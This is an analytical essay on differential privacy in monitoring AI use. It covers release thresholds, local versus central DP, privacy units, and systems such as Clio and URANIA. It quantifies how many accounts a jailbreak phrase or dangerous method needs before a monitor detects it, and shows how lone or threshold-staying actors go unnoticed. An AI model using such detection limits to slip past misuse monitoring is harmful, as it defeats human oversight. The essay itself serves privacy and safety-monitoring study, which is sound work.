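Counting over a year instead of a week helps when a dangerous method spreads slowly. If one new account a month tries it, a weekly count of new accounts never exceeds 1, while the yearly total reaches 12 and is almost certain to set off the alarm. But the reader doesn't find out until the end of the year. Innocent accounts also accumulate. A cell that receives one by mistake every ten weeks will contain about five after a year, and the random variation in that number will be larger than the added noise.

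A lone actor who is active all year adds only 1 to a table that counts distinct accounts. If the provider instead counts each week of activity, the actor adds 52, but protecting the whole account then requires 52 times as much noise, because one account could change the total by 52. The actor stands out only if the provider protects each week separately, and everyone's weekly privacy losses then add up.

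### A larger budget for chosen cells

In the reference setting, a provider has no privacy budget to shift from other cells to the most important ones. Each account can enter only one cell, so every cell can already use the full ε = 1, and a higher ε for the dangerous cells would raise the ε of the whole release. Both facts follow from parallel composition, a rule that Bittner, Sarwate and Wright (2018) state in general form in *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection*.

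Dividing ε unequally can help when the same account appears in several tables. Suppose the provider publishes five tables and each account is counted in one cell of each. An equal split gives each table an ε of 0.2, and a reader needs 36 accounts in an otherwise empty cell to reach 80 percent power. If the provider instead gives 0.8 to the table of dangerous requests and 0.05 to each of the other four, the reader needs only nine accounts there. The noise in the other tables would have a standard deviation of 28, which is negligible for a count of 40,000.

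The census shows that the best division of the privacy budget depends on what readers want to know. *Census TopDown* (2022) found that giving more of the budget to the lowest levels may suit small areas, while larger districts were most accurate when tracts received more. Between its April 2021 test and the final release, the Census Bureau more than doubled the total budget for people but cut the blocks' share from 51 to 4 percent, partly to protect people's locations better. The blocks' own budget therefore fell to about a fifth of its earlier size.

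A provider that cared only about catastrophic misuse could instead use its whole privacy budget on the dangerous cells. But even if it published no other table, at a total ε of 1 an otherwise empty cell would still need eight accounts for a reader to have an 80 percent chance of detecting them.

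## How common items are found and rare ones left out

So far, the provider has listed every cell of the weekly table in advance. But nobody can list a new attack method or jailbreak phrase (wording that makes a model ignore its safeguards) before someone has seen it. The provider can instead take its categories from the data, by counting the accounts that used each phrase and publishing the phrases that enough accounts used. Doing this under DP is called partition selection.

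Differential privacy has to protect the choice of which rows appear in a table as well as the counts in them. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who counts users by device model. If only one user owns a rare model, the table has a row for that model only when that user is in the data. The row's presence therefore reveals that the user is in the data, even if noise is added to the count.

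### Why a unique phrase almost never appears

Let p(n) be the probability that a release includes a phrase that n accounts have used. If nobody has used the phrase, it is not in the data, and the software has nothing to publish, so p(0) = 0. The records with one user of the phrase and the records with none are neighbours, and the definition of DP gives

p(1) ≤ e^ε · p(0) + δ = δ

In the reference setting, a phrase used by only one account therefore has at most a one in 100 million chance of appearing in a given release. With weekly releases, it would appear at most about once every 1.9 million years on average.

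The limit on the chance of releasing a unique phrase doesn't depend on ε, because ε appears only in a term multiplied by zero. Raising ε to 8 would expose a lone actor in a listed cell, but it wouldn't help reveal an unlisted phrase. An actor who stays in a revealing listed cell can become detectable after 17 weeks at the earliest, whereas each further week of using a unique phrase adds at most δ to the chance of its release. After a year, the chance that any of the 52 releases has shown the phrase is still below one in 1.9 million. If δ = 0, partition selection can't release any phrase, however popular, because p(1) = 0 forces p(2) = 0, and so on for every higher count.

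The limit is much stricter than for listed cells because noise cannot create a phrase, so any phrase in the release proves that somebody typed it. DP allows that kind of proof about a single contributor only with probability δ. A published count of 1.3 in a listed cell, by contrast, may be pure noise, so it never proves that anyone is there.

This protection is worth having because rare strings can be private. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for new words on Google's phone keyboard, where people also type addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. An algorithm that only counts strings can't distinguish a phone number that one person typed from a jailbreak that one person invented, because both have a count of 1.

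A provider could try to get around the limit by listing every possible phrase in advance and adding noise to each count, including the zeros. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^21 possible five-word phrases. To keep the average number of published phrases that are absent from the data to one per release, the provider would have to publish only phrases with a noisy count above 49. Partition selection works with a much lower threshold.

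### The release threshold

The standard recipe goes back to work on publishing search logs in 2009, according to Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*. The provider counts the accounts that used each phrase, adds Laplace noise to each count, and publishes the phrases whose noisy count reaches a threshold T. It has to set T so high that a phrase with one user gets through with probability δ. The noise then has to be at least T − 1, which happens with probability ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

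T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

In the reference setting, T is about 18.7.

Desfontaines and colleagues asked whether any other rule could publish more. If each account contributes one phrase, the DP inequalities have to hold at every step from n users to n + 1, and a rule that satisfies them at every step is private. The best rule therefore raises the probability as fast as the inequalities permit:

p(n + 1) = min( e^ε · p(n) + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p(n) − δ), 1 )

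The first two terms are the same two limits that apply to a test for one contributor. Starting from p(0) = 0, the rule gives p(1) = δ, and the first term then makes the probability grow by a factor of roughly e^ε with each further user. In the reference setting, it applies up to 18 users, where

p(n) = δ · (e^(nε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

From 19 users on, the second term applies, and each additional user reduces the probability that the phrase stays unpublished by about the same factor. That probability reaches zero at 37 users.

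| Accounts using the phrase | Published under the Laplace recipe | Published under the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.013% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 17 | 9% | 14% |
| 18 | 24% | 38% |
| 19 | 62% | 77% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% |
| 22 | 98% | 99% |

A phrase needs 20 accounts for an 80 percent chance of publication, compared with eight in an otherwise empty listed cell. Finding a phrase without knowing what to look for therefore takes 12 more accounts, but it gives the reader the phrase's wording and produces no false alarms.

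Raising ε lowers the threshold but does not change the limit for one user. At ε = 8, the optimal rule almost always publishes a phrase with four users and publishes one with three users 9 percent of the time, but a phrase with one user still has only a one in 100 million chance of being published. Raising δ to 10^-6 would lower the threshold by about five accounts, but it would bring back the risk, described earlier, of exposing ten accounts per release.

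Desfontaines and colleagues proved that when each account contributes only one phrase, no mechanism can publish more phrases on average than this rule, even one that processes all the phrases together. Google's *partition selection* documentation lists ready-made versions in C++ and Go, and Liu and colleagues use the rule to choose keywords for their chatbot summaries.

### Accounts that use several phrases

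People type more than one phrase a week, which raises the threshold. The simplest way to account for this is to divide ε and δ by the number of phrases each account may contribute, which Desfontaines and colleagues recommend when that number is three or fewer. With three phrases per account in the reference setting, a phrase needs 54 users to be more likely than not to be published.

Harrison and Manurangsi show that there is then often no single best rule. Suppose two phrases have one user each, and the same person may have typed both. The rule that publishes the most on average from this dataset publishes either both phrases or neither. Because it ties the phrases together, it does worse than another rule on a dataset where one of them has three users. A provider therefore has to choose which kinds of data its rule should do well on.

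Most recent progress concerns this case. In the usual method, each user divides a limited amount of weight among their items, and very popular items receive far more than they need to pass the threshold. Chen and Zadimoghaddam (2025), in *Securing private data at scale with differentially private partition selection*, build on this method with an algorithm called MaxAdaptiveDegree. It moves some of the excess weight to items just below the threshold, without increasing any one user's total influence. Harrison and Manurangsi improved the two-round version by replacing the step that adds noise and applies the threshold with one that decides only whether to publish an item. They also compared methods under Rényi DP, a variant of DP that adds up the privacy loss of many releases more precisely. They found that a method that adds noise to the counts, and so can publish them as well, has to publish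 fewer items for the same privacy.

These improvements help phrases that have almost enough users, but not phrases with only one user, because p(1) ≤ δ for every private algorithm. Chen and Zadimoghaddam write that their algorithm "cannot return low frequency items that would violate privacy".

The usual measures of success can hide this loss. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025), the paper behind MaxAdaptiveDegree, defines the goal as publishing as many different items as possible, so every item counts the same. Chen and Zadimoghaddam ran the algorithm on Common Crawl, a public collection of web text with almost 800 billion entries. The words it published accounted for 97 percent of these entries. That is an excellent result for building a vocabulary, but a monitor may still miss every phrase that only one person used, since all of them can fit into the other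 3 percent.

If the provider counts exact phrases, a jailbreak that 100 people each word differently becomes 100 phrases with one user each, and the release will almost certainly show none of them. The provider therefore has to group messages by meaning before counting them. It could also list one cell in advance for dangerous requests that fit no known method. Like a merged cell, this cell would show that something is wrong but not which methods the accounts are using.

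### When every device adds its own noise

The thresholds above assume central DP, where the provider counts the real phrases and then adds noise. In local DP, each user's report already contains noise when the provider receives it. Finding heavy hitters, the items that many users share, therefore takes far more users under local DP than under central DP.

An analyst who already knows a phrase can ask every account whether it has used it. Under randomised response at ε = 1, each account gives a false answer 27 percent of the time. If nobody has used the phrase, about 2.7 million of 10 million accounts will still answer yes, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Each real user raises the expected number of yeses by only 0.46, so the estimated number of users has a standard deviation of about 3,000.

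An 80 percent chance of detecting the phrase, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, requires an increase of 3.93 standard deviations, as with the cell of security researchers. About 12,000 users, or 0.12 percent of all accounts, must therefore use the phrase. A single user raises the probability of an alarm from 0.1 to 0.1001 percent.

The error grows with the square root of the number of accounts because every account adds independent noise, including accounts that have nothing to do with the phrase. Independent errors partly cancel, so 100 times as many accounts produce only ten times the error. A service with a billion accounts would need about 120,000 users of the phrase to detect it. That is a ten times smaller share of accounts than on the smaller service, which helps someone studying popular phrases. But the larger service is worse for finding small groups, since a group of 50,000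 could go unnoticed there.

A better algorithm cannot remove the square root. Smith and Bassily (2015), in *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms*, proved that the worst error in the estimated number of users of any item must be at least of the order of

(1/ε) · √(n · ln d)

where n is the number of accounts and d the number of possible items. The limit holds however much computing power the analyst has. They prove it with a very simple case, in which one unknown item is common and everyone else holds a random item. The factor ln d is there because the analyst has to distinguish the real item from the luckiest of all the others. For the 3 × 10^21 possible five-word phrases, the formula gives about 22,000 accounts, apart from a constant factor.

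Smith and Bassily contrast this with central DP, where the error need not depend on the number of possible items. Central DP can find the most common item if it leads the next by about ln(1/δ)/ε users. In the reference setting, that is about 18 users, which is close to the release threshold.

They also gave the first efficient method with an error as low as the limit allows. Later work made such methods more efficient. In *Asymptotically Optimal Locally Private Heavy Hitters via Parameterized Sketches* (2021), each user sends a single bit, and the server stores only about √n numbers. But the number of users an item needs in order to be found is still of the same order.

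### Searching for a phrase nobody knows

An analyst who doesn't know the phrase cannot ask about it, and there are far too many possible phrases to ask about each. One solution is to build the phrase up from its beginning, since the first letters of a common phrase must be at least as common as the phrase itself. Sun and colleagues describe how Google did this for new words on its keyboard:

1. The server starts with all single characters and picks a random group of users.
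2. Each device in the group takes a word that its user typed and the dictionary lacks, and finds the part of it that is one character longer than a beginning already on the server's list. If "COV" is on the list and the user typed "COVID-19", the device uses only "COVI".
3. The device randomises this answer before it sends it. At Google's settings, it sends 46 candidates out of about a million, and the true one is among them about half the time.
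4. The server adds up the votes, keeps the 10,000 most common beginnings, and repeats the process with a new group of users.

If a word's ending passes the last vote, the word goes on the list of discoveries. Because of the second step, a device never sends a whole long word at once.

*Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) describes another way to divide the work. The server turns each item into a string of bits and splits the users into as many groups as there are bits. Each group reports on one bit, together with a short code that keeps different items apart. The server then assembles the item from the majority answer for each bit.

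Splitting the users into groups makes rare phrases even harder to find. With 15 groups, each contains a fifteenth of the phrase's users, but the noise within the group falls only by a factor of √15. So the phrase needs at least √15 times as many users as before, or about 46,000 in the reference setting. This estimate is low because the phrase has to pass every round to be found.

### Shuffling and secure aggregation

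A middle way is to keep the analyst from knowing who sent which report. In shuffling, a separate server removes the senders' identities and mixes the reports before the analyst sees them. Since nobody can connect an answer with an account, each device can add much less noise for the same protection against the analyst. Sun and colleagues use the following limit on the resulting central ε, where ε is the local value and n the number of reports:

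central ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^ε − 1) · ( 4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε + 1)n) + 4/n ) )

With 10 million reports and δ = 10^-8, the devices can use a local ε of 10.7, and what the analyst sees still has a central guarantee of about ε = 1. (The formula assumes one account's answer is replaced rather than removed, which makes little difference here.) At 10.7, only about one answer in 44,000 is false, so a known phrase that nobody has used gets about 225 false yeses, with a standard deviation of 15. A phrase then needs about 60 users to be detected, instead of 12,000.

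Secure aggregation replaces the mixing server with cryptography, so the analyst's server learns only the sum of the reports. Some methods then add no noise on the device. *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* (2019) presents one, TrieHH, which searches by prefix as Google's method does. At each step it asks only a random sample of the devices, and it keeps a prefix only if a minimum number of them vote for it. The randomness of the sample provides the privacy. According to the survey *Federated Analytics* (2023), TrieHH gives central DP without collecting the raw data and avoids the large loss of accuracy under local DP. *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* (2023) points out that TrieHH does not satisfy local DP, because it adds no noise on the device. A phrase with one user can get only one vote, so TrieHH can never find it if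 the minimum is two or more.

The table compares the arrangements in the reference setting.

| Arrangement | Accounts needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Central DP, otherwise empty listed cell | 8 |
| Central DP, phrase not listed in advance | 20 |
| Shuffled reports, known phrase | about 60 |
| Local DP, known phrase | about 12,000 |
| Local DP, unknown phrase, 15 groups | at least 46,000 |

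Most of the difference between 60 and 12,000 comes from whom users have to trust. At a local ε of 10.7, anyone who sees the reports before the shuffler mixes them can read nearly every answer correctly, so users have to trust whoever runs the shuffler, much as they have to trust the provider under central DP.

### What deployed systems have found

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the first large deployment, a local DP system in Google's Chrome browser. Google used it partly to learn how often malicious software had changed users' settings, for instance by redirecting their searches. Each browser encoded a setting as a short pattern of bits and randomised the bits. Analysts then compared the combined reports with a list of candidate settings, so they could measure how common a hijacker's web address was only if it was already on the list. *Building a RAPPOR with the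 Unknown* (2015) extended the method to strings that are not on any list.

RAPPOR also limits what an analyst can learn from repeated reports. If a browser randomised its answer afresh each day, an observer could average out the noise and recover the truth. Each browser therefore stores a randomised version of its answer and bases all later reports about the same setting on that version. The stored errors don't average out over time across the whole population either, so a year of daily reports cannot reveal a small group that the stored answers hide.

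Apple uses a related method for Genmoji, custom emoji that users create by describing them. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* explains that Apple's servers ask randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and the devices send anonymous, noisy answers. Apple sets the noise so that a term can be discovered only if hundreds of people use it, and presents this to users as a guarantee that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered." With 10 million accounts, local DP at ε = 1 could not detect a term used by only hundreds of people. Detecting a known term at that threshold would take a local ε of about 7.

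Google's keyboard search involved 15 million users of American English. The local guarantee had an ε of 10 for each word, which aggregation strengthened to a central ε of 0.315 at δ = 10^-10. Sun and colleagues calculated that a word contributed fewer than 45 times had at most a 5 percent chance of being released, so a word needs more than 45 contributions to be found reliably.

The search found "afternoonish", "dragonborn", "srry" and "yayyy", among other words, including Spanish ones that bilingual users had typed. Together, the words it found made up 16.8 percent of the unknown words that a test group typed. In earlier trials with rare words from the existing dictionary, the best settings had covered 92 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the final search used a different way of choosing words on each device, but it suggests that unknown words are spread much more thinly. The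 search missed over 80 percent of the unknown words typed, even though they were harmless and nobody was trying to avoid detection.

In 2025 Google moved the search close to central DP. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the older system took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. This is expected, because in a small population a larger share of users must use a word for it to be found. In the new system, devices encrypt their words and send them to a sealed part of a server's processor, which the server's administrators cannot read. The software there counts the words, adds noise and applies a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week instead of 10 per device per day.

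This greatly improves both accuracy and privacy, and it lowers the number of users needed to discover a new word from the level local DP requires towards the 20 or so of the central model. The exact figure depends on δ and on how many words each device may send. But no person can look at the raw words, so if the threshold hides a dangerous one, a monitor can't go back and search for it. Van Overveldt and Ramage caution that the protection depends on the hardware, which attackers may be able to get around.

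When AI use is monitored this way, such systems can find jailbreaks that people copy from one another and methods that have already spread. How early these are found depends on where the noise is added. Suppose one account uses a new jailbreak phrase in the first week, and the number of users doubles every week. Under central DP with the optimal rule, the phrase has a 5 percent chance of appearing in the output in the fifth week, when it has 16 users, and is almost certain to appear in the sixth, when it has 32. Under local DP, even an analyst who already knows the phrase and checks for it each week has only a 35 percent chance of detecting it in the fourteenth week, when more than 8,000 accounts are using it. If the first user never shares the phrase, neither system is likely to find it.

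## Whether the message, the account or the person is protected

The thresholds so far count accounts because the reference setting treats each account as one contributor, but the definition of DP doesn't require this. DP hides the difference between two neighbouring datasets, and a provider can define that difference as one conversation, everything one account did, or everything one person did. The same actor can count as one contributor or as 200, depending on which the provider chooses. In its draft guidelines on evaluating DP guarantees, NIST (2023) considers this choice in many ways more important to real-world privacy than the value of ε.

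### Three units and a cap

Under record-level DP, sometimes called event-level, neighbouring datasets differ by a single record, such as one message or one conversation. Under account-level DP, they differ by all the records of one account. Under person-level DP, they differ by all the records of one person, across all their accounts. Papers often use "user-level" for both account-level and person-level DP. Ted points out that a "user" may be a device, an account or a household, so someone with several devices or accounts may get a weaker guarantee than the label suggests.

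The DP inequality is the same for all three units, but the unit determines which pairs of datasets are neighbours, and therefore the sensitivity. For a table that counts conversations, the sensitivity is 1 if the unit is a conversation. If the unit is an account, the sensitivity is the largest number of conversations an account could have, and if that number has no limit, no amount of Laplace noise can satisfy the inequality.

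The provider therefore needs contribution bounding, a cap on how much one contributor can add to a statistic. NIST's draft describes two simple methods. The provider can keep the first k records from each user and discard the rest, or keep k records chosen at random. The sensitivity is then k, and the noise grows in proportion to k.

The cap k is hard to choose. According to *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024), a loose cap can require noise orders of magnitude larger than a typical individual needs, while a tight one cuts off the tail of the distribution, where the data may be "most anomalous or interesting". Suppose one account has 200 of the 210 conversations in a cell and ten other accounts have one each. A cap of 1 reduces the count from 210 to 11 before the provider adds any noise.

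The cap can also leak information. If a provider sets it to the weekly total of its busiest account and publishes it, readers learn that account's total. Amin and colleagues warn that choosing a cap from the data without DP invalidates the formal guarantee of everything computed afterwards.

### 200 conversations in one week

Suppose an actor has 200 dangerous conversations in a week from one account, and all of them fall into an otherwise empty cell. The table now counts conversations instead of accounts. As before, ε is 1 and the reader accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

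| Protected unit | Actor's addition to the count | Scale of the noise | Count that sets off the alarm | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 200 | 1 | 6.2 | practically 100% |
| Account, cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.27% |
| Account, cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 124 | 0.27% |
| Account, cap of 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,243 | 0.27% |

Under record-level DP, the actor's 200 records count as separate contributors, and the noise is negligible. Under account-level DP, the noise hides the actor almost completely. Raising the cap on each account's contribution doesn't help, because the noise grows as fast as the actor's contribution. The 0.27 percent limit for one contributor at ε = 1 then applies to the whole account, whatever the account did.

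The protected unit matters in the same way for phrases that nobody listed in advance. A jailbreak phrase that one account uses in all 200 of its conversations is certain to be released if the provider applies the optimal release rule to conversations, but has a one in 100 million chance of release if the provider applies the rule to accounts.

A record-level count of 200 still doesn't show whether a lone actor had all 200 conversations or 200 people had one each. A reader could tell if the provider also published a count of accounts, which would be close to 1 in the first case and close to 200 in the second. But the release as a whole would then protect only single conversations.

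Many systems protect a unit in between, such as everything one account does in a day. If the actor is active every day and the provider publishes a daily table at ε = 1, the result of Kairouz and colleagues on repeated releases limits a test's power to 25 percent after a week. The test needs at least 17 days to reach 80 percent, instead of the 17 weeks for weekly tables. A provider could instead set a total of ε = 1 for everything an account does in a year. A year of daily activity would then raise the probability of an alarm at any time in that year from 0.1 percent to at most 0.27 percent.

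### Whom record-level protection exposes

Record-level DP makes the 200 conversations stand out to a monitor only because it doesn't protect the account behind them. By group privacy, its ε for the account is 200, and the guarantee is equally weak for anyone else who has 200 conversations about one subject.

NIST's draft illustrates the problem with a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Record-level DP hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The draft also mentions smart electricity meters, where record-level DP protects a single reading but not a trend, such as heavy use by Bitcoin mining equipment.

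The draft proposes testing any unit by writing down two hypotheses that an adversary would like to tell apart and checking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. If they aren't, the guarantee at the stated ε doesn't cover the harm from telling them apart. A monitor wants to distinguish "this account had no dangerous conversations" from "this account had 200". An employer may want to distinguish "this employee never asked about multiple sclerosis" from "this employee asked 200 times", and may know enough to recognise the employee in a cell for that illness, language and region. In both cases, the two datasets are neighbours under account-level DP but not under record-level DP. No choice of unit protects the employee without also protecting the account with dangerous conversations, because the unit is defined by how much data someone contributes, not by what the data is about.

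A provider could count conversations in the dangerous cells and accounts everywhere else. This would protect the patient, but not a mislabelled vaccine researcher or a journalist who spends weeks investigating a weapons programme. Such people probably far outnumber attackers, and the count looks the same for both groups. The approach would also miss an actor with only one dangerous conversation, because that actor is a single contributor under every unit.

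I think the case for account-level DP in published tables is therefore stronger, even though it hides the persistent attacker.

 

NIST's draft guidelines favor the same choice for privacy reasons alone. They call user-level protection "the safest default" and warn that limits which reset every day or month can be much weaker, since they don't cover activity that repeats from one period to the next. NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025. The choice is still difficult in practice, and *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) argues that system designers need more detailed guidance on choosing a suitable unit for a given privacy risk.

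### What current systems protect

Few large deployments protect everything a person does. The table shows some of the privacy units in Ted's list of deployments and the kind of activity that each guarantee doesn't cover at its stated ε.

| Deployment | ε | Protected unit | Not covered at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, app use in Windows (local DP) | 1.67 | one user's data in six hours | use that continues all day |
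| Google Trends, choice of queries to display | 2 | one user and one query | one user's searches for several related queries |
| Google, Environmental Insights Explorer | 2 | one user's week | travel that repeats every week |
| Wikimedia, weekly editor statistics | 2 | one editor's week in one project and country | editing over several weeks or projects |

Facebook's dataset on shared links protects individual actions, such as viewing or sharing a link. Facebook set the noise so that, for each type of action, 99 percent of users have a guarantee of ε = 0.41 covering all their actions of that type. The most active 1 percent have a weaker guarantee. Liu and colleagues protect a single AI conversation and describe user-level DP as an open problem.

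Publications don't always make clear which unit is protected. Google once shared mobility data with researchers at ε = 0.66, and the resulting paper could have led readers to think this guarantee covered each user. The guarantee covered only whether a user made a trip between two particular areas in one week. According to Ted, a published clarification followed after other researchers pointed this out.

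Wikimedia's page-view statistics show how hard it is to protect people without tracking them. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the foundation deliberately keeps no persistent identifier for readers, so its servers can't tell which page views came from the same person. Instead, each reader's device limits its own contribution. It stores a scrambled record of the pages visited that day and marks the first ten different ones for inclusion. The server counts only the marked views, so no device adds more than ten a day, even though the server can't tell which views came from the same device.

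This came too late for the older data, which Wikimedia had stored only as hourly totals. For data from February 2017 to February 2023, Wikimedia protects 30 page views a day at ε = 1, so a person who viewed 90 pages in a day has an effective ε of 3. For earlier data it protects 300 page views, because the system then counted every edit preview as a view, and a busy editor could accumulate many.

Even the newer method protects a device for one day, not a person. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that if someone regularly visited the same page from several devices over a long period, the published data could show it.

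### When accounts and people don't match

Amin and colleagues point out that people who worry most about privacy often open a new private session for each embarrassing website. A system that treats a browser cookie as a person counts them as a new contributor each time, so they get the least protection. An actor with many accounts likewise gets less protection if the system treats each account as a person. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz note in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that automated accounts already coordinate their use of AI assistants.

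Under account-level differential privacy, ten accounts that make the same kind of request in the same week count as ten contributors, even if one person controls them all. In an otherwise empty cell, they set off the alarm 99 percent of the time, but the reader can't tell whether the accounts belong to one person or ten. In a busy cell, ordinary variation hides them, as it would hide ten unrelated customers.

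With AI agents, the number of contributors depends even more on how the provider keeps its records. A person who runs 300 agents from one account counts as one contributor under account-level DP, but as 300 if the provider files its data by agent and protects each agent separately.

Stolen credentials have the opposite effect. The provider attributes the thief's conversations to the customer who owns the account, so the two people share one contributor's protection. If the provider keeps a random sample of each account's conversations, most of the sample may be the customer's ordinary work. The thief looks like an innocent customer to a reader of the table, and perhaps to the provider.

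Something similar happens when a company builds an app on a provider's model. Thousands of people may use the app through the company's single account, and the provider may not know who they are. If it does, each conversation has two owners, the company and the end user. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for such data, which adds a record only if none of its owners would exceed their limit. But if the company's limit is 20 conversations, the table will include at most 20 from all the app's users combined, and a dangerous one is unlikely to be among them.

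Person-level DP would treat the ten accounts as one contributor and separate the thief from the customer, but the provider would have to know which records belong to which person. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) points out that a per-user privacy budget assumes this grouping is known, although linking a person's accounts is part of what an attacker tries to do. Amin and colleagues see a conflict with data minimisation, the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible, because correctly bounding each person's contribution requires stable identifiers. In the extreme case, the provider must store these identifiers next to the raw data for as long as the data exists.

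Person-level DP therefore depends on information similar to that used by the identity schemes that make many people uneasy, so it is not an alternative to them. A provider that can apply it properly has a list of which accounts belong to the same person. Its staff could use that list to discover that one person controls forty accounts, but in the published table those accounts would add at most one contributor to a noisy count.

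## What happens to rare uses in summaries of AI conversations

AI providers study usage through written summaries as well as tables of counts, because nobody can list in advance everything that people ask a chatbot. A language model reads a sample of conversations, and the system groups similar ones and describes each group in a sentence or two. Clio, built by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic and since renamed Anthropic Insights, works this way. The summaries it produces for research hide a lone actor about as well as a DP table would, even though Clio doesn't use DP.

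### How Clio works

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. The prompt tells the model to leave out names, places and other personal details, but to be specific about harmful subjects.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into k clusters, each around a central point.
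3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model names and describes each remaining cluster. It sees 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside, which help it work out what sets the cluster apart.
5. A model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad themes and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

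Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the raw texts contained private information. The first step reduced this to 1.5 percent, and none of the final descriptions scored below 4 for privacy. The team considered formal guarantees such as DP hard to apply to free text, so they relied on several layers of protection and tested them.

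### Where a single dangerous conversation goes

A dangerous conversation may never enter the sample. If a provider randomly draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. Even an actor with 200 dangerous conversations has only a 39 percent chance that at least one is sampled.

If the conversation is in the sample, k-means must assign it to a cluster, and usually puts a single unusual conversation in a larger cluster nearby. A question about growing a dangerous pathogen might end up among a thousand questions about laboratory methods. The model that describes this cluster is given only 50 of the thousand answers, so there is a 5 percent chance that the dangerous one is included. Even then, the model is prompted for a name that fits most of the answers. This ordinary aggregation would hide the conversation even if Clio had no privacy rules.

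An actor with many similar conversations in the sample might get a separate cluster. Clio would then discard that cluster in the third step, because all its conversations come from one account. In this respect the minimum number of accounts works like account-level DP. Under partition selection, a phrase that only one account uses appears in the release with probability at most δ, and a minimum of two or more accounts reduces that probability to zero.

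With a fixed minimum of 50 accounts, a cluster with 49 never appears and one with 50 always passes the size test. Someone who controls 49 of the accounts can therefore learn whether one more person belongs to the cluster, which DP rules out. The minimum still hides an unusual person from readers who know little about the other accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. They keep the exact number of clusters secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

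OpenAI also uses a minimum group size. According to Annamalai and colleagues, it sorts ChatGPT conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 labels fixed in advance, and publishes only results aggregated over at least 100 users. If the minimum applies to each label, 99 people could use ChatGPT for the same dangerous purpose without appearing in any published figure. In the reference setting, a DP table would probably reveal eight accounts in a listed cell that was otherwise empty, so a simple minimum can hide small groups better than DP does. If the minimum applies instead to all the users from whom a percentage is calculated, a figure of 1 percent could represent a single person.

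Anthropic's safety staff can see more than readers of its research can. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace clusters back to accounts. Using Clio this way helped them find a network of spam accounts. An actor with 200 similar conversations could stand out under these settings, but one with only one or two would still disappear into a larger cluster.

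Filtering conversations before clustering them can make rare uses easier to find. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations related to politics and ran Clio only on those. A rare use makes up a larger share of a filtered sample and is more likely to get its own cluster. But somebody must already know what to filter for, and much of the detection then happens in the filtering rather than the clustering.

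### URANIA, a version with differential privacy

Liu and colleagues set out to build a similar system with a DP guarantee from end to end. Their system, URANIA, begins as Clio does, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into numbers. After that, each step that uses the conversations satisfies DP:

1. A DP version of k-means places the cluster centres.
2. URANIA adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
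3. For each sampled conversation in the remaining clusters, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
4. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes a description from the most common keywords alone.

The model in the last step is given no conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how well it follows instructions. The keyword list is also produced privately, using partition selection to choose words that many conversations share.

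Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million chats. They compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio without DP. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appear in URANIA's. The table gives the total ε for each setting, which is the sum of the ε used for the cluster centres, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

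| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 0.907 | – |
| "Very low" | 17 | 0.723 | about 3,700 |
| "Low" | 14 | 0.461 | about 3,300 |
| "Medium" | 8 | 0.271 | – |
| "High" | 5 | 0.078 | about 300 |

The labels are relative. Even the "high" setting has an ε five times that of the reference setting, and it protects only a single conversation.

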